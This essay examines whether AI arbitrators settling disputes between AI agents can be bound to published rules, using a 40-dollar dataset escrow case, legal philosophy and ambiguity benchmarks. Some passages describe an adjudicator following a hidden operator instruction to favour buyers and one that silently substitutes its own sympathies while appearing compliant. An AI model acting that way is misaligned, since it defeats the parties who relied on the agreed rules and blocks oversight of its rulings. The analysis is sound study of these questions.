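# Can AI adjudicators be bound to published rules when AI agents are in dispute?

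## Disputes between AI agents, and what it means to bind the adjudicator

An AI agent is a computer program that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. It may look for a supplier, negotiate a price, pay a bill, or complete and submit a piece of work. Most of today's agents run on a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to write and reason in words. Other software connects the model to a browser, a database or a wallet, so that its output turns into actions. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes a commercial race to build such agents that was already under way in late 2024, when Anthropic released an agent that operates a computer.

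When a buyer and a seller both use AI agents, the agents can agree to a deal that neither the buyer nor the seller has read. Some of these deals fail, for example because the goods come late or the two sides meant different things by the same word. An adjudicator then has to make a ruling on who wins and what happens next. In arbitration, the parties agree in advance to accept the ruling of a private adjudicator instead of going to court. Several organisations now want AI systems to do that job. Such a system could apply rules that both sides were able to read before they dealt with each other, or it could consider the whole dispute and choose the outcome it judges best. The question is whether anyone can hold it to the rules.

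Interest in AI adjudicators comes largely from how small agents' payments are. Circle's *Beyond agentic payments* (2026) cites a year-long study by the crypto trading firm Keyrock, which counted 176 million payments by agents, totalling 73 million dollars. Most were under 30 cents, and the average was about 41 cents, which is too little to pay a human arbitrator. Delay is also a problem. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect agents to trade at speeds and scales that people cannot directly oversee. An agent that must wait three weeks for a refund before it can buy a replacement is of little use to its principal. The market is still small, and Circle, which sells the digital dollars that agents mostly pay with, concedes that large institutions have not yet entered it. Circle adds that most organisations have not worked out how to resolve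 a dispute when the buyer is an agent.

Circle is the company behind Arc, a blockchain, which is a ledger shared by many computers so that no single one can rewrite it. By Arc's account, the network went live on 16 September 2026. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) summarises an interview a month later in which Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined a project for Arc. If a person or an agent hired an agent for a task and the two sides disagreed over the work, AI jurors or arbitrators, alongside human arbitrators, would review it before anyone decided whether to release the payment. Allaire also mentioned staking, in which participants deposit money that they stand to lose if they misbehave. He did not present any of this as a working service. Circle's earnings presentation of 4 November described an agent sector for Arc with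 identity checks, user mandates and records of what agents did. EconoTimes' *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace* (2026) reports that this was also still in progress.

The plan follows from Allaire's wider view that an economy of software agents "must run on software money, software contracts, and software governance", as quoted in *Agentic commerce is coming* (Brady, 2026). Others are working along similar lines. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) has an AI Arbitrator, and a service called Internet Court puts disputes to panels of models. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the *Agentic Arbitration Protocol Community Group* wants to write formats that let agents file, defend and resolve disputes with no human involved. In EconoTimes' account of the Arc interview, Allaire discussed who would judge disputes and what they would decide about, but not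 the text they would have to apply.

### A dispute over forty dollars

Escrow makes a ruling easy to carry out. The buyer gives the payment to a third party, who holds it until the deal is done and then pays the seller or refunds the buyer. On a blockchain, the third party can be a smart contract, a program stored on the ledger that pays out when it receives the right instruction. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for such contracts, with three roles. A client creates a job with a written description and an expiry time, and locks up the money. A provider submits the work. An evaluator, whom the client names at the start, then sends either "complete", which pays the provider, or "reject", which refunds the client. In a walk-through for developers, Arc (2026) ran the whole sequence on its test network with a 5-dollar job, the review of a market brief. Arc's documentation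 also lists, under *Agentic economy*, a sample application in which an AI system checks the work and settles the escrow.

In a slightly larger job, a buyer's agent pays 40 dollars into escrow for a dataset. The job description asks for "at least 10,000 valid records by 12:00". At 11:58 the seller's agent delivers a file of 10,000 records. The buyer's agent checks it and finds that 300 of them duplicate others in the file. The published rules (the text fixed before the dispute and open to both sides) do not define "valid".

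Nobody disputes that the file came on time and holds 10,000 records, of which 9,700 are distinct. If a duplicate counts as a valid record, the seller has met the job description and gets 40 dollars; if it does not, the delivery is 300 records short and the buyer gets the 40 dollars back. Many people would prefer a split, such as paying the seller 38.80 dollars for the 9,700 distinct records at the agreed rate and returning 1.20 dollars to the buyer. However, the job description does not provide for a split, and the basic ERC-8183 contract has no instruction for one.

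Disputes over ambiguous specifications seem to be common. Stone (2026), in *ADRP*, a draft protocol for disputes between agents from the company SwarmSync.AI, says they make up about 40 per cent of cases on Kleros, a decentralised arbitration service. Stone therefore separates two kinds of dispute. If the parties wrote their terms as checks that a program can run, such as a count of records, code resolves the dispute. If the terms are missing or too vague, the dispute goes to arbitrators. For transactions of up to 1,000 dollars, the arbitrators are a panel of AI systems with four hours to rule. The parties are always the two principals. An agent may flag a problem, but only its principal, or a delegate the principal has authorised, can file a dispute.

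Filing a dispute costs 10 per cent of the transaction's value, with a minimum of one dollar, and the winner gets the fee back. The buyer of the dataset would pay 4 dollars. Disputing a 30-cent purchase would cost a dollar, more than three times the purchase price. Even with AI arbitrators, the smallest deals may not be worth disputing one at a time.

### Rules, standards and purposes

The job description contains two kinds of term. "By 12:00" had a definite meaning when the buyer's agent wrote it, but whoever decides the dispute will have to settle what "valid" means. The legal economist Louis Kaplow based an influential distinction on this difference in timing. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) defines a rule as a legal command whose content is decided before people act, and a standard as one whose content is decided afterwards. "Delivery after 12:00 is late" is a rule, while "Delivery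 within a reasonable time" is a standard, because the seller finds out what was reasonable only when an adjudicator has ruled.

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how finely a command separates cases from when those distinctions are supplied. "By 12:00" is a very crude rule, while ten pages on what makes a record valid, covering duplicates, empty fields and misspelt names, would be an elaborate one. An adjudicator who takes the word "valid" and works out an equally elaborate test after delivery is still applying a standard, because the seller could not have read the test in time. Whether a rule or a standard is more efficient depends partly on how often the same question comes up.

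In the dataset case nobody chose a standard. The buyer's agent probably thought "valid" was clear enough. Either way, the adjudicator has discretion, meaning room to choose between rulings, and the text contains no answer to hold it to.

Even if the parties had closed the gap with a proper rule, it would still sometimes give a result that looks wrong. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer centres his account of rules on this problem in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). For Schauer, a rule is a generalisation that somebody adopts for a purpose but that never fits the purpose exactly. DeCew's review of the book gives the example of a ban on alcohol for people under 21. Schauer calls such a rule under-inclusive because it fails to cover some people its purpose would cover, in this case those over 21 who cannot drink responsibly. The ban is also over-inclusive, since it stops some twenty-year-olds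 who would have drunk sensibly.

The 12:00 deadline has the same two faults. Suppose the buyer set it because an analysis starts at 12:30. A flawless file that arrives at 12:01 is late, though it would serve the buyer just as well. A file that arrives at 11:58 but takes an hour to convert is on time, though it is useless to the buyer. An adjudicator can treat the deadline as a summary of its purpose and set it aside whenever following it would not serve that purpose. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making. Under it, the deadline itself never decides the result, because the adjudicator always asks what would have served the buyer. Alternatively, the adjudicator can enforce the deadline even against the file that arrives at 12:01. Schauer calls a generalisation treated this way "entrenched", and only an entrenched generalisation is a rule in the full sense. *The Deceptive Nature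 of Rules* makes much the same distinction between a rule of thumb and a "serious rule", which fixes what to do in every case that falls within its terms.

On Schauer's account, a generalisation is entrenched because people treat it in a certain way, not because of its wording. The same sentence can therefore be a rule for one adjudicator and a rule of thumb for another. Publishing a text on a ledger that nobody can alter fixes the wording, but it does not determine whether the adjudicator will treat the text as a rule.

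Joseph Raz had earlier described the same attitude from the point of view of the person who holds it. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz distinguished ordinary reasons for and against an action from higher-order reasons, which bear on whether to act on the ordinary ones. An exclusionary reason is a higher-order reason not to act on certain other reasons. Raz later illustrated the idea with two people who refer a quarrel to an arbitrator and agree to abide by the result. If one of them then reconsiders the merits and complies only where the arbitrator got them right, that person has misunderstood the agreement. The ruling was meant to replace the merits as a basis for action, not to be weighed alongside them.

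Published rules can bind the adjudicator in this way. When the file arrives at 12:01, the harmlessness of the delay is a good reason to pay the seller, but a bound adjudicator leaves that reason out of its decision instead of weighing it and finding it too weak. The adjudicator must still find out when the file arrived and work out what the words of the rule mean, sometimes by considering their purpose. It excludes only the reasons for preferring one outcome to another once the facts and the meaning are clear.

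### Five conditions

These ideas can be put compactly. Write *R* for the published rules and *F* for the facts of a case. Applying the rules to the facts is then a function,

*ruling = f(R, F)*,

and it has no other inputs. For the dataset, *F* is a file of 10,000 records that arrived at 11:58 with 300 duplicates in it. As the rules stand, *f* gives no single answer. Add to *R* the sentence "a record that duplicates another is not valid", along with one that refunds the buyer in full for a short delivery, and the answer is a refund of 40 dollars.

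A real adjudicator's decision can depend on more than *R* and *F*. Everything else that can affect it is *X*, which includes who the parties are, how well their agents argue, what instructions the adjudicator's operator has given it, what outcome it would favour if it were free to choose, and, if it is a language model, randomness in how it generates text. The real adjudicator is therefore a function *A(R, F, X)*. Holding it to the rules means making *A(R, F, X)* equal *f(R, F)* whatever *X* is, and having a remedy when it does not. From here on, an adjudicator counts as bound when it meets five conditions.

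1. The rules are fixed. The text exists before the dispute, both sides can read it, and nobody alters it for the case in hand.
2. The rules settle the case. For these facts, *f(R, F)* has exactly one value.
3. The rules decide the ruling. The adjudicator arrives at that value because the rules lead there. Other rules would have changed the ruling where they lead elsewhere, and a different *X* would not have changed it.
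4. A departure can be detected. Someone other than the adjudicator is able to find out that the ruling differs from *f(R, F)*.
5. A departure is corrected. Someone has the power to replace the wrong ruling, and uses it.

The last two conditions belong in the definition because an adjudicator can follow the rules without being bound by them. An adjudicator that applied the rules perfectly every time would be faithful even if nobody checked. But the parties could not tell it from an unfaithful one, and they could do nothing if it changed, for example because its operator replaced the underlying model overnight. A contract binds someone when others can hold that person to it, and "bind" has the same meaning here.

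The ERC-8183 draft is a useful test of the conditions because its design is so spare. The job description is fixed when the client creates the job, and both sides can read it. But Crapis and colleagues state that once the provider has submitted the work, a malicious evaluator can complete or reject the job "arbitrarily". The evaluator may attach a reason to its decision as a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a longer document. This would help an auditor, but it is optional. There is no arbitration, and a rejection is final. For high-value jobs, the draft recommends reputation systems or staking, which may discourage malicious evaluators but do not reverse their decisions.

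The evaluator may even be the client. In Arc's walk-through, the imagined client is comfortable filling both roles, at least for a first implementation. In the dataset case, the buyer's agent would then decide whether 300 duplicates cost the seller 40 dollars. If the evaluator has not acted by the expiry time, anyone may trigger a refund to the client, even if the work has been delivered. Had the buyer's agent set the expiry at 12:00 to match the deadline, the seller would have delivered on time and could still have lost the money two minutes later because the evaluator had not acted. An evaluator under this draft may well be fair, but the draft does not bind it.

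Other projects address a single condition. In the AAA podcast episode *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?*, Bridget McCormack, the AAA's president, explains a Legal Context Protocol she is developing with David Fisher of the blockchain company Integra Ledger. The protocol puts the legal terms of a transaction at a known location, where the agents can find and verify them, and sends a hash of the terms with the payment. Changing one word of the terms would change the hash, so both sides can later prove which text they agreed to. This does much to keep the rules fixed, but it would not help decide what "valid" means, and the AAA presents the protocol as an answer to one narrow problem.

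### What being bound is not

A bound adjudicator can still get the facts wrong. Suppose the rules exclude duplicates, but the adjudicator's count misses them and it pays the seller for 10,000 valid records. It has applied the right function to the wrong facts. The buyer has a real grievance, and the remedy is better evidence or a better counting tool. An adjudicator that counted correctly and then paid the seller out of sympathy would need a different remedy. The definition also doesn't require an adjudicator to reach the outcome that is best all things considered. In the 12:01 deadline example, that outcome differs from the one the rules require.

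It is easier to make an adjudicator predictable than to bind it to rules. An adjudicator that refunds the buyer in every dispute is completely predictable, but its rulings do not depend on the rules. In the notation above, *A* is constant and does not depend on *R*. Measuring consistency is therefore not enough to show that a model is bound, because a model that gives the same ruling a hundred times in a row may be following the rules or may have a steady preference for that outcome.

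An impartial adjudicator does not favour a party because of who that party is. An adjudicator with no rules at all can be impartial by caring equally about both sides and splitting the difference in every dispute. An adjudicator that faithfully applies a one-sided rule will produce one-sided results, even if it is impartial. For example, if the published rules refund the buyer whenever the arbitrators miss their time limit, as Stone's draft does, buyers will benefit from slow arbitrators, but the adjudicator that applies the rule has shown no bias. Any bias is in the rule, which both principals could have read before they signed.

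Obedience to the operator, meaning whoever runs the adjudicator, is the property most easily mistaken for being bound, because a language model normally receives both the operator's instructions and the published rules as text alongside the case. A trading platform that wanted to please its buyers could add a line telling the model to prefer refunds in doubtful cases. An obedient model would follow that line, but a bound one would not, because the seller never had the chance to read it, which makes it part of *X*. The platform may publish a preference for buyers as a rule, and the adjudicator should then apply it to new deals. An adjudicator that does whatever its operator tells it is therefore bound only for as long as the operator chooses to give it nothing but the rules.

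### The adjudicator that happens to agree

The hardest case for the definition is an adjudicator that ignores the published rules but reaches the decision they require. For example, a rule refunds the buyer for any delivery after 12:00, and a file arrives at 12:20, when the buyer has already had to start work without it. The adjudicator orders a refund on the ground that the buyer was let down. The rule required the same refund, but the adjudicator paid no attention to it, so the question is whether the adjudicator was bound.

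By the definition, the adjudicator was not bound, because the rule did not decide its ruling. Changing either the facts or the rule shows this. If the file had arrived five seconds after the 12:00 deadline, had been flawless, and had not been needed until one o'clock, the rule would still have given the buyer a refund, but this adjudicator would have paid the seller. If the deadline had instead been 12:30, the file that came at 12:20 would have been on time, but the adjudicator would still have felt that the buyer was let down and ordered a refund. A bound adjudicator would have given the opposite ruling in both cases.

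A correct ruling can still be faulted for how it was reached, because the parties rely on the text when they plan. A seller's agent that reads a deadline of 12:30 will plan its work around that time, and perhaps take on another job first. If the adjudicator's sympathies actually decide the case, the text the agent relied on has no effect on the outcome, and the seller will learn this only by losing.

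Agreement also flatters an adjudicator's record. Let *a* be the share of disputes in which the rules and the adjudicator's own preference point the same way, and let *c* be how often it follows the rules in the remaining disputes. Leaving aside plain mistakes, the share of its rulings that conform to the rules is

*a + (1 − a) × c*.

Sensible rules mostly give sensible results, so *a*, the share of cases in which the rule and the adjudicator's own preference agree, is likely to be high. If *a* is 95 per cent, an adjudicator that never follows a rule it disagrees with still conforms in 95 per cent of its cases. One that follows such rules half the time conforms in 97.5 per cent, and a fully faithful one conforms in 100 per cent. A platform that advertised 95 per cent compliance would therefore give its customers no evidence that the rules had any effect. The three adjudicators differ only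 in disputes where the rule and their preference conflict, and an ordinary caseload contains few of these.

Whether an adjudicator is bound to the rules doesn't depend on its motives. It may apply them because it was trained to or because it thinks reliable rules are good for trade, or its reasons may be unclear. It is bound if its rulings change when the rules change and stay the same when only its preferences favor a different result. This test suits language models because a model's written explanation of a ruling may not show what produced it, but anyone with access to the model can change the rules in a test case and run it again.

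Some adjudicators may give the rules weight without treating them as binding, and this type may be more common than one that ignores the rules or one that excludes everything else. Suppose an adjudicator will follow a rule only if doing so causes no more than 10 dollars' worth of unfairness. When a seller delivers a file worth 3 dollars one minute late, it enforces the deadline. In the dataset dispute, suppose the rules now exclude duplicates and refund the buyer in full for any shortfall. Applying them fully would take 38.80 dollars' worth of good records from the seller for nothing. That is over the limit, so the adjudicator splits the money. In Raz's terms, it never excluded the merits; it only required a stronger case on the merits before it would depart from a rule. A test set of small, mildly unfair cases would not distinguish it from a bound adjudicator, and the parties would discover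 the difference in the disputes where most was at stake.

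## Whether a written rule can settle a case in advance

The second of the five conditions requires the rules to give exactly one result on the facts of the case, because an adjudicator cannot reach a ruling by following rules that do not determine one. Some lawyers and philosophers doubt that a written text can ever give exactly one result. Their argument has three steps.

1. Words have unclear edges. For any general word there are things that neither clearly fall under it nor clearly fall outside it.
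2. No rule states all the conditions of its own application. Anyone who adds a second rule on how to apply the first has only added more words, which somebody must apply in turn.
3. So someone has to choose what the rule requires, and the text does not make that choice.

If the argument works, text alone cannot bind any adjudicator, human or artificial.

The premise about unclear edges is hard to deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives the example of a law under which driving on bald tyres is careless driving. A new tyre is not bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald. Repeating that step leads to the absurd conclusion that no tyre is ever bald, yet nobody can name the molecule at which the reasoning fails. The same is true of "valid". One misspelt name does not make a record invalid and fifty garbled fields do, but no particular error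 marks the change.

An English case from 1951, *Garner v Burr*, shows why a rule cannot state all its own conditions of application. Parliament had made it an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court disagreed because the Act was meant to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage. Both courts knew the facts and understood the words, but they seem to have disagreed about whether to read a criminal statute narrowly, in fairness to the accused, or broadly, in line with its purpose. The statute contained no instruction on that, and if it had, the courts could have disagreed about how to apply the instruction.

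Even so, the premises don't fully support the sceptic's conclusion, which requires that a text always leave a choice open. They show only that it sometimes does.

### Vehicles in the park

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Schauer (2008) explains in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart was answering the American legal realists, who in Hart's view had spent too long on difficult appeals and so thought the law less settled than it is. An ordinary car is plainly a vehicle, and a judge can fine its driver without asking what the rule ought to be. Hart called such cases the core of the rule. He called the doubtful cases, such as roller skates or a toy car, the penumbra, and there the judge has discretion. Hart called this fringe of doubt "open texture". He thought it had advantages, because it lets judges deal sensibly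 with things that nobody foresaw.

Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, denied that language fixes even the core. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller thought nobody could tell whether the ban covered this truck without asking what the ban was for. His other example, which Schauer thinks is better, is a rule against sleeping in a railway station, aimed at people who might try to live there. A passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train is physiologically asleep, so the rule applies.

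Schauer answers that these examples work only if a rule's words can settle what it requires, which Fuller denies. The truck is a puzzle only because it is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the vehicle ban. The words settle that the rule bans the truck, and Fuller's real complaint is that this result is foolish. That may be a reason for an adjudicator to depart from the rule, but they can depart from it only if the rule already requires something.

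In the dataset dispute, "by 12:00" has a large core. A file that arrives at 11:58 is on time, and one that arrives at 12:20 is late. The phrase also has a penumbra, because an upload might start at 11:59 and finish at 12:01, or the two agents might be using different time zones. The 300 duplicates fall in the penumbra of "valid".

Ronald Dworkin rejected Hart's view that judges have discretion in such cases. He argued that the law almost always has a right answer, which a judge finds by working out what best fits and justifies legal practice as a whole. Even if there is a right answer in this sense about what "valid" means, it would do little to bind the adjudicator. The seller's agent could not have worked it out at 11:58, and an auditor who disagreed with the ruling would struggle to show that it was wrong.

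Nobody seems to know how many disputes between agents fall in the penumbra. Most uses of a rule never lead to a dispute, so adjudicators see a disproportionate number of doubtful cases. Stone's figure for Kleros, that about 40 per cent of cases depend on unclear specifications, is no help because it comes with no data. Stone's only reference for Kleros is its homepage, and the acknowledgements credit the figure to "Archaeologist", one of the agents in a brainstorming session behind the protocol. Evidence on human contracts has been similarly hard to trace. Adams Drafting's *What Proportion of Litigated Contract Disputes Are Caused by Drafting Glitches?* describes a search for a Harvard study that its writer remembered reading had measured the share, but he could find nobody who had heard of it.

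### Whether past use fixes a rule

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a doubt that applies to the core as well, and Saul Kripke gave it its best-known form in 1982. In Kripke's example, someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person had done before fits both operations. Explaining that "plus" means counting two heaps together does not help, because the person's past uses of "count" are finite too.

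An adjudicator's past rulings can also fit more than one rule. Suppose an adjudicator has excluded duplicates in a thousand disputes, all involving files of fewer than 10,000 records. Those rulings fit both the rule "exclude duplicates" and the rule "exclude duplicates in files of fewer than 10,000 records".

The usual reply is that a shared practice fixes the rule. People learn to add from one another, agree on nearly all the answers, and correct anyone who says 5. Schauer makes a similar point with baseball. Before the American League and the National League played each other in the regular season, their umpires called strikes differently, although both used the same written rulebook. An American League umpire was still not free to use the National League's strike, and would have faced criticism or a penalty for trying. This reply concedes to the sceptic that the rulebook alone did not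 determine what a strike was, but holds that the rulebook and the practice together did, which is enough to bind an umpire whose league the players know.

Training gives a language model something like a practice. The model learns from text by people who use words such as "vehicle" and "late" in broadly the same way, and it can apply those words in new sentences. Kripke's problem still matters in practice, because the training examples are finite and fit many patterns, and people find out which pattern the model learned only when an unusual case comes up. Human learners face the same problem, but other people correct an umpire whose rulings drift, while a model in use is corrected only if somebody arranges it.

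It is also unclear whose reading of a rule a model will share. Data traders may have a settled view that duplicates do not count, and a model trained mostly on general text may not have learned it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Clifford and colleagues that different interpreters of the same written principles agreed only 73 per cent of the time. A model's judgments also depend on what question people answered when they labelled its training data. Afrouzi's *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) describes work by Balagopalan and colleagues in which people were more lenient when they judged whether a post broke a rule against hate speech than when they judged whether it contained hate speech. Models trained on the judgments of whether posts contained hate speech flagged posts that people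 applying the rule would have let through.

### Rulings from correlations

Afrouzi's own argument is that even a perfect match with human practice would not be enough. Afrouzi imagines two judges. One is a Martian who knows every particle in the universe and uses physics to predict the ink marks a human judge would have put on the page. The other is a "syntax monster" that predicts the same text from statistical patterns in earlier texts. Both reproduce the human ruling word for word, for example that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. But if Tom asks why, the true answer is about particles or patterns of letters, and neither is the kind of reason that could justify taking his money. Afrouzi holds that AI judges are in the monster's position because they work by correlation, and that better technology will only make their predictions more accurate. On this view, written reasons do not help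 because the ruling did not rest on them.

Whether rules bind the monster depends on how it would respond to different rules. It is assumed to predict the human judge perfectly, so if the judge would rule differently under a 12:30 deadline, the monster would too. Its rulings are therefore as sensitive to the rules as the judge's. Afrouzi could accept this, because the argument is about what makes a ruling legally valid, and Afrouzi grants from the start that the outcomes might be identical.

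Afrouzi has more trouble explaining why the same argument doesn't rule out human judges, since brains run on electrochemistry, which has no more to do with justice than statistics has. Afrouzi replies that human reasoning happens at a higher level than the neurons, and that an algorithm's statistics already are the higher level of its circuits. This assumes that a model has no further level at which a rule helps determine the answer, and researchers would have to look inside models to find out. Afrouzi also describes AI as only ever predicting what people would regard as correct. That fits poorly with models trained on problems with checkable answers, where the reward depends on whether a program runs or a proof holds. Afrouzi admits that juries, which give no reasons for their verdicts, are a powerful objection.

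The most useful part of the article for agents' disputes is Afrouzi's exemption for traffic lights and breathalysers. The law requires drivers to stop, and the red light is only one element of that requirement. A system that counts duplicates under an agreed definition looks much like a breathalyser, since the contract requires the refund and the count only triggers it. The comparison fails once the rules leave the meaning of "valid" open. The losing side will then want to know why the adjudicator preferred one reading, and a correlation would not explain this well.

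### Measuring ambiguity before a dispute

Drafters can look for gaps before anyone relies on the text. Dong and colleagues define a text's ambiguity by how much people disagree when they apply it to particular cases, and call their measure DELTA. Each rater answers two questions about each case: does the text permit this, and does it prohibit this? A rater who thinks the text permits the case scores it 1, and one who thinks the text prohibits it scores it 0. A rater who answers no to both questions, because the text does not seem to address the case, scores it 0.5. If *m* is the average over all raters, the disagreement on that case is

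*d = 4 × m × (1 − m)*.

This is 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer, and 1 when the raters split evenly or are all unsure. The DELTA score is the average of *d* over the cases.

Suppose ten raters apply "at least 10,000 valid records" to three files. All ten accept a file of 10,000 distinct records and reject a file of 5,000, so *d* is 0 for both. Six accept the third file, which has 300 duplicates, and four reject it, so *d* is 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.96. The average is 0.32, but it would be 0 without the third file. A text's score is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other texts that the same raters have applied to the same cases.

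Paying people to rate every job description would cost more than most agents' deals are worth, so Dong and colleagues built a version that uses language models instead. One model takes two texts at a time and invents situations that comply with one and violate the other. It also describes stakeholders with opposed views, and a cheaper model answers as each of them. To test this version, the researchers wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from platitudes to tight legal definitions, and used 20 real campus controversies as cases. Thirty Americans, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, rated each policy.

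The model-based scores had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the human scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Simpler methods did worse. A dictionary that rates about 40,000 words for concreteness was almost useless. A model that rated each policy's ambiguity directly, on a scale from 1 to 7, did only a little better, and it still did poorly when prompted to imagine how people might disagree.

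Another test used misleadingly worded policies. Ten sounded vague but were read consistently, and ten sounded concrete but depended on a term that two groups read differently. DELTA ranked the ten consistently read policies as the least ambiguous, while the direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. Dong and colleagues designed this test to show where direct ratings fail, so it is weak evidence of how DELTA would perform on a text designed to mislead it. Drafters should still be wary of terms that sound precise, such as "valid", because different groups may read them differently.

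A correlation of 0.48 on 20 policies in one field is enough to flag clauses for review, but not to certify that a clause is clear. Dong and colleagues also cite evidence closer to trade. Hall and Paschal (2026) had a language model score the clarity of prediction-market contracts, which pay out if a stated event happens. Someone using the scores to tell a contract that later ended in dispute from one that did not would be right about three times in four.

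Some drafters leave a term vague on purpose, to get agreement now and argue later. In four online public consultations in Taiwan and Austria, Dong and colleagues found no sign that more ambiguous proposals won more support across opposing groups. Commercial bargaining may be different.

### Splitting a rulebook into parts

Gaps can also arise from the way clauses fit together. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RuleSafe-VL*, took public content policies from platforms such as Meta and YouTube and broke them into 93 atomic rules, each a single condition that a reviewer can check. They then recorded 92 relations between these rules, of four types:

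- **Override:** one rule defeats another, as an exception does.
- **Gating:** one rule must hold before another applies.
- **Threshold:** one rule moves the point at which another takes effect.
- **Independent:** both rules matter, but neither affects the other.

The dataset contract can be broken into parts in the same way. The number of records matters only if the file arrives by 12:00, since a late file fails whatever it contains. A clause that excludes duplicates overrides a general definition of "record". A clause that allows a 1 per cent error rate would lower the threshold from 10,000 valid records to 9,900.

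Lu and colleagues call a case decidable if the conditions it meets lead to one outcome, and underdetermined if some missing context could change that outcome. For example, a platform might allow a gory picture in a medical lesson but not in a post for children. The reviewer should give no verdict before knowing which it is. Of the 2,166 cases, 1,248 are underdetermined.

Ten models that read both images and text did badly on these tasks. Lu and colleagues scored them out of 100 with macro-F1, a measure that gives rare categories as much weight as common ones.

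| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Finding which conditions a case meets | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Working out how the rules relate | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Telling decidable from underdetermined cases | 64.5 | 88.9 |

Supplying the list of rules and relations raised scores on the last task by at most 5.5 points, and lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.8. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models give a decision when they should withhold one. Their breakdown only partly supports this. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.4 per cent on cases that were underdetermined from the text, the image and both together, but it scored only 8.2 per cent on cases that were decidable from all three, so it looks unreliable both when it should decide and when it should not. The newest of the ten models date from the first half of 2026, and their successors may do better.

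The undecided cases in RuleSafe-VL lack a fact, which an adjudicator can ask the parties to supply. In the dataset dispute, the adjudicator has every fact but no definition of "valid", and more evidence about the file will not show what the word was supposed to mean.

### Repairing "valid records"

The two agents could have attached terms like these to the job:

1. A record is valid if every field in the attached schema is filled in and no earlier record in the file has the same customer number.
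2. If the schema and the job description conflict, the schema prevails.
3. Whoever claims that a record is invalid must identify it and show why. Otherwise it counts as valid.
4. If fewer than 10,000 records are valid, the buyer gets a full refund.
5. If these terms do not decide the matter, the adjudicator rules "not settled by the rules", and each side gets half the payment.

Under these terms the original dispute ends in a full refund, because the buyer's agent can list the 300 records with repeated customer numbers. The result is harsh, but the seller's agent could have predicted it. The order of priority in the second term stops either side from choosing the document that suits it. The burden of proof in the third term decides the case when the facts are uncertain. For example, if the file became corrupted after delivery and nobody can tell how many duplicates it held, the seller gets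 paid.

A new gap soon appears when some records have "unknown" in the telephone field and the parties disagree about whether that field is "filled in". The burden of proof can't settle this, because they agree on what the field contains. The definition has moved the open texture from one phrase to another, as the sceptic would predict. It has probably also left much less of it, and the drafters could check this by running DELTA on the old and new wording with the same files.

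Contract law has a default for unclear wording. Under article 4.6 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, an interpretation against the party that supplied the unclear terms is preferred, according to UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*. If the buyer's agent wrote the terms, "unknown" counts as filled in. This default gives drafters a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help when both agents took their terms from the platform's template. The adjudicator must still judge whether the wording is unclear.

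Stone relies on a different default. If the buyer does not object within a set time, normally 72 hours, silence counts as approval and the seller is paid without anyone having to interpret the deal. For disputes that go ahead, the draft includes a category for ambiguous specifications, but a panel can only pay the seller, refund the buyer or split the money. In Stone's worked example, an agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, for a principal who wanted Portland, Oregon, but whose instructions named no state. The panel gives the buyer $175 and the seller $75. That may be fair, but no term of the deal sets those amounts. Later panels must cite or distinguish the decision, so it could become a rule for future buyers, but this buyer and seller had no such rule when they made the deal.

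By ruling "not settled by the rules", the adjudicator would have acknowledged the gap, and the half-and-half term would then have fixed the payment without anyone choosing a figure after the event. Splitting the payment requires an escrow contract that can divide the money, which the basic ERC-8183 contract cannot do. Allowing such rulings also invites abuse, because an adjudicator could call a clear rule unclear to avoid the result it gives, and a party about to lose would have reason to encourage this. One safeguard is to make the adjudicator write down two readings that the terms leave open, with the result under each. That is easy for "unknown" in a telephone field, but harder for a file that arrived at 12:20, because the adjudicator would have to produce a reading of "by 12:00" under which the file was on time.

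## Whether models apply a rule when the outcome looks unfair

Under the repaired terms attached to the job, the only correct ruling in the dataset dispute is that the seller loses all 40 dollars because of the 300 duplicates. Suppose the seller's agent adds that its principal is a student who needs the money for rent, and that the buyer has already made good use of the other 9,700 records. These claims are irrelevant under the terms, but they might still sway the adjudicator. The third condition for being bound is that the rules determine the ruling, and a dispute where sympathy favors the side that should lose under the rules is a good test of it.

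### A war crimes appeal and a car accident

Legal scholars tested human judges this way before anyone tested a language model. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. Some judges read about a sympathetic defendant and others about an unsympathetic one, which should have made no legal difference. The researchers also varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent, an earlier ruling that courts normally follow. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent but did not mention what the defendant was like.

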